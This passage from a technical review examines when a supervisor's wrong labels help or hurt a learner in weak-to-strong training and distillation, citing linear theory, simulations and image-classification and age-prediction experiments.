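Here ‖h‖² is the average of h² over new inputs, and ⟨h, k⟩ is the average of the product hk. The error with true labels is ‖f − Tf‖². The term ‖Te‖², which comes from passing the supervisors' error through the learner, can only increase the total error. Wrong labels can therefore help only if the overlap ⟨Te, f − Tf⟩ is positive, which happens when the learner turns the supervisors' error into something resembling the part of f it would miss with true labels. In the table, the overlap is positive when the strong coefficients are overstated and negative when they are understated.

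The overlap vanishes if the learner always returns the best approximation to its labels that it can represent. The target model then inherits only the part of the supervisors' error that it can represent. If a supervisor's mistakes depended only on a feature that the target model lacks, and that feature were uncorrelated with the others, the target model would inherit none of those mistakes.

Li and Cai give an example of two scenarios in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5. The target model's error is 3 in one scenario and 6 in the other, depending only on whether the target model can represent the larger of the errors.

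The same split affects how to weight several supervisors. Suppose the first has a squared error of 1, of which the target model would inherit 0.01, and the second has a squared error of 0.1, all of which it would inherit. If their errors are uncorrelated, the most accurate mixture puts 91% of the weight on the second supervisor, and the target model inherits an error of 0.083. The best mixture for the target model puts 91% on the first, which reduces the inherited error to 0.009. Li and Cai prove that the ratio between these two inherited errors can be arbitrarily large, although the absolute difference stays bounded in their construction.

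Knowing the size of every supervisor's error and the overlap between every pair is not enough to determine how much of each error the target model inherits. For example, if the mixture has a squared error of 0.2 and the target model would have an error of 0.1 with true labels, the target model's error after training on the mixture could be anything from 0.1 to 0.3, so it could be lower or higher than the mixture's.

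Picking the supervisor that the target model improves on most is also unsafe, though much of the weak-to-strong literature reports this comparison. The rule favors supervisors with large errors that the target model filters out. It doesn't account for the errors that remain, so it too can be arbitrarily worse than the best weighting.

Adding a supervisor to a mixture helps when its inherited errors differ enough from the mixture's. When weights cannot be negative, the exact condition is that the inner product of the new supervisor's inherited error with that of the current best mixture is less than the squared norm of the mixture's inherited error. An inaccurate supervisor can meet this condition while a more accurate one fails it because its errors are too similar to the mixture's.

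### Finding the useful supervisors

The inherited error depends on the true function, so one cannot compute it from the supervisors' outputs alone. Li and Cai show this with three independent features, u, z and v, each equal to 1 or −1 at random. The target model can use u and z but not v. One supervisor outputs 2u + z + v and the other outputs −2u + z − v.

If the true function is u/2 + v, the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8. If it is −u/2 − v, the best weights are 3/8 and 5/8. The inputs and the supervisors' outputs are identical in both cases, so unlabelled data cannot distinguish them. Equal weights give an error 0.25 above that of the best weights in either case, and no method that uses only the outputs can guarantee a smaller average excess over the two cases. Nor can such a method determine whether training a target model would reduce the error. A model trained on the first supervisor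 alone has an error 1 higher than that supervisor's in one case and 3 lower in the other.

A few true labels can be enough to choose weights for k + 1 supervisors, because this requires estimating at most k numbers, however many features the target model has. The expected loss from estimating them is roughly kσ²/n′, where n′ is the number of true labels set aside for the purpose. In simulations the loss, multiplied by n′/σ², was 2.16 for two unknown numbers, 4.27 for four and 8.65 for eight.

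For Gaussian features, Li and Cai give an exact error for choosing the weights by least squares. If the best mixture of the trained models has excess error R and the target model can represent the truth, the result is

R + (σ² + R)k/(n′ − k − 1)

With four supervisors, R = 0.1, a noise variance of 1 and 100 true labels, the mixture's error is 0.134, compared with 1.02 for the earlier least-squares fit of 50 coefficients to 100 labels. With 1,000 true labels, least squares does better, with an error of 0.053 compared with 0.103 for the mixture. The formula treats the trained models as given, so it leaves out any error from training them on too few of the supervisors' labels.

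Knowing how the supervisors were made can further reduce the number of true labels needed. If each supervisor was made by applying a known training rule to the true function, its outputs reveal part of that function. Masked supervisors are an extreme case because their outputs reveal the true coefficient of every feature they use. Such exact knowledge is unlikely for human annotators or large language models, and it cannot be verified with unlabelled data.

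All the experiments by Li and Cai use artificial data. In one, they generated supervisors and compared each one's accuracy with its value to the target model. The rank correlation was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors spread evenly over all directions, and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They built the structured errors deliberately and leave open whether real supervisors have similar ones. But they cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that gains in weak-to-strong training depend on how a supervisor and its student complement each other as well as on accuracy.

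The theory also assumes one fixed linear learner. Retuning the ridge penalty for each set of labels would break this assumption, as would ordinary finetuning of a neural network.

### Supervisors for models trained by gradient descent

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies linear models trained by stochastic gradient descent. Training uses each sample once and adjusts the coefficients slightly to reduce the error on that sample. The coefficients in strong directions approach their final values quickly, while those in weak directions barely move from zero. The number of samples and the step size therefore set a cutoff in the spectrum, much as the effective penalty τ does for the minimum-norm fit.

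The supervisor trains on m samples with true labels, and the target model then trains on n fresh inputs that the supervisor has labelled. The target model inherits all of the supervisor's error in directions above the cutoff, but only a small fraction in directions below the cutoff, because it has barely begun to learn them. The target model also has its own training error, which vanishes as n grows.

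Another part of the error remains even with unlimited data. If the supervisor lacks a feature that the target model could have used, the target model never learns that feature's contribution. By this reasoning, a masked supervisor only hurts the target model, as it does in least squares with more samples than features.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues define a distillation efficiency ratio to measure how much a supervisor amplifies the available data. It is the excess error of a model trained on m true labels, divided by the excess error of the same model trained on n labels from the supervisor. Excess error is the error above that of the best predictor the model can represent. A ratio above 1 means the supervisor's labels led to a better model.

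They prove that the ratio exceeds 1 when the target model has only some of the supervisor's features and n grows without limit. When a model lacks some features, their contribution to the true labels acts as noise and makes its other coefficients less precise. The supervisor has those features and can fit their contribution, so it estimates the shared coefficients more precisely, and the target model learns these estimates from the supervisor's labels.

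The ratio can also grow with m. Suppose the eigenvalues of the supervisor's features decline as i^(−2), those of the target model's features decline as i^(−4), and the true coefficients are of similar size in every direction. The ratio then grows roughly as m^(1/4) or faster, so it increases roughly tenfold or more for every 10,000-fold increase in m.

In these results, the target model has an unlimited supply of the supervisor's labels, while the truth-trained model has only m true ones. The main simulation is similarly unequal, with 500,000 labels from the supervisor against 2,000 true labels for a model with 100 features. The target model nearly matched its supervisor and beat the truth-trained model. That helps where unlabelled inputs are plentiful, but it does not show that one label from the supervisor is more useful than one true label.

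For weak supervisors, Wu, Zhang and colleagues assume that both models can represent the truth and that all the signal lies in a few strong directions. Anything the supervisor has learned in the other directions is therefore random error, and a target model that stops training early mostly avoids learning it. In simulations with 100 features, of which 1 to 50 carried signal, the target model's error was lowest partway through training.

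Here the target model succeeds because it does not learn the supervisor's errors, whereas in the theory of optimal supervisors, the best supervisor for a minimum-norm fit has errors that the target model needs to learn. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also show that the performance gap recovered, the measure used by Burns and colleagues, approaches 1 as m grows. Their derivation takes the truth-trained model's error to be zero, so it cannot produce a value above 1.

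### Image classifiers trained on a small network's labels

Ildiz and colleagues tested their ideas on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The supervisors were three networks with three convolutional layers each, and they had 28,286, 58,342 and 127,094 parameters. The target model was ResNet-50, a much larger network already trained on other images. The team finetuned one copy of it on the true labels and others on each supervisor's predictions.

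In all three cases, the target model was more accurate than its supervisor but less accurate than the copy trained on true labels. Ildiz and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the supervisors not selecting features as the theory requires. The theory's rule for masked supervisors keeps the strong directions intact and drops only the weakest, and nothing in the training of a small convolutional network makes it follow that rule.

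The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it. A test would need at least one supervisor that followed the rule, or a measurement of which directions each supervisor kept. Several other differences from the theory could also account for the result.

Both stages of the experiment used the same training images, whereas in the theory the target model trains on fresh inputs. The supervisors had been trained on the true labels of the images they later labeled, so their predictions on those images may be much closer to the truth than their predictions on new ones. The theory also concerns squared error and a linear model, while this experiment finetuned a whole network to classify images.

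### Predicting age from photographs

In an experiment by Wu, Zhang and colleagues that is closer to the linear theory, a supervisor's labels did beat true ones. The task was to predict people's ages from face photographs in the UTKFace dataset, with 20,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. The supervisor was a large pretrained network, ViT-L/16, finetuned on the true ages. The target models were three smaller pretrained networks, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Only their final layer was trainable, so each was a linear regression on fixed features.

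Each target model trained on the same 20,000 images, labeled with either the true ages or the supervisor's predictions. All three did better with the predictions. The gain was larger for networks whose feature eigenvalues declined faster relative to the supervisor's.

This comparison does use equal numbers of labels, but the supervisor was stronger than its students, and nobody designed its errors to help them. The students more likely benefited from cleaner labels. A face does not determine a person's exact age, so true ages vary in ways no model could predict from a photograph, and the supervisor's predictions average out much of that variation. The three networks have between 512 and 2,048 features, far fewer than the 20,000 images, and at that sample size a supervisor's errors can only hurt a student trained by least squares.

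Training ran for only 20 passes through the data, so the experiment cannot entirely rule out that some shrinkage remained for the supervisor's errors to offset. The choice of supervisor also favoured distillation somewhat, because Wu, Zhang and colleagues evaluated the supervisor on the test images after each pass and kept the version that did best.

The same set-up could test the theory directly. A regression on all 20,000 labelled images would give a good estimate of the true coefficients for one of the smaller networks, and the images alone would give the eigenvalues. An experimenter could then apply the best gains for a sample of, say, 200 images, label those images with the result, and compare the model trained on these labels with one trained on the true ages.

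### Eigen-directions in trained networks

Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues had already shown in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation* (2023) that distillation exaggerates gradient descent's tendency to learn strong eigen-directions first. They proved this for a simple model and demonstrated it in multilayer and convolutional networks. The effect resembles that of the best supervisor, which also favours strong directions over weak ones, but it is a by-product of training, and its size does not adapt to the learner's sample.

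Training only on the teacher's labels does not always improve the student. Nagarajan and colleagues found it insufficient in a case where the teacher did not fit its own training labels perfectly, though how poor the fit had to be varied between datasets. On CIFAR-100, the teacher's labels helped more than the true ones even when the teacher misclassified 4% of the training images, and adding the true labels helped only when it misclassified more. On the harder Tiny-ImageNet, adding them helped even when the teacher misclassified just 2%.

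These results suggest that the shortfall on CIFAR-10 may also have come from the small supervisors misclassifying many of the training images. The target model would then have learned from labels that were wrong for reasons unrelated to dropping weak features.

In a study of weak-to-strong training, Wu, Zhang and colleagues fitted an age predictor to ResNet-18 features from 1,000 labelled photographs, then trained a linear layer on a stronger network, CLIP-ViT-B/32, to match its predictions. Most of the squared size of the trained coefficients lay in a small share of the 768 eigen-directions. Among several pretrained networks they examined on ImageNet, the more accurate ones needed fewer eigen-directions to retain 90% of their performance. Both findings support the assumption that the signal in such tasks lies in few directions, but the experiments did not test how changing a supervisor's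 coefficients affects its student.

Self-distillation on real datasets gives more direct evidence about deliberately altered labels, but the results are mixed and also come from linear models.

### Which errors help

A supervisor's errors can help only if they are systematic and the learner shrinks its coefficients, because they help by offsetting that shrinkage. Suppose every supervisor coefficient in the two-level example is off by 20%, which gives the supervisor an excess error of 0.04. The table shows how the target model's error depends on the direction of the supervisor's errors.

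| Supervisor's coefficients | Target model's excess error |
|---|---|
| All correct | 0.304 |
| Strong too large, weak too small | 0.256 |
| Strong too small, weak too large | 0.403 |
| Too large or too small at random | 0.329 |

Random mistakes make the target model worse on average because their overlap with the learner's shortfall averages zero, so they add error without offsetting the shortfall. Systematic mistakes can do more harm than random ones if they change the labels in the opposite direction from the changes that would help for the given spectrum.

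The supervisor's errors must also suit the learner's sample size. With 400 samples, the supervisor that works best for 100 samples would raise the learner's error from 0.051 to 0.159.

A supervisor trained on limited data meets these conditions only in part. Ildiz and colleagues extend their error formula to a supervisor that is itself a minimum-norm fit, and in simulations with 100 features the measured errors matched the formula well. Such a supervisor shrinks weak coefficients the most, as it should, but it also shrinks strong ones slightly and adds random errors.

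In the two-level example, suppose the supervisor trains on 200 samples with noiseless true labels and then labels 100 fresh inputs. Its average coefficients alone would give the target model an error of 0.265, better than the 0.304 from true labels, but its random errors add 0.049, for a total of 0.313. A supervisor trained on 300 samples does slightly better than the true labels, at 0.299. But training the target model directly on those 300 true labels would give an error of 0.106.

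Human mistakes can also be systematic. A doctor who ignores a subtle symptom when grading cases acts much like a masked supervisor. Whether that helps the learner depends on how much the symptom varies across patients and how many graded cases the learner will see, and neither affects what the doctor overlooks.
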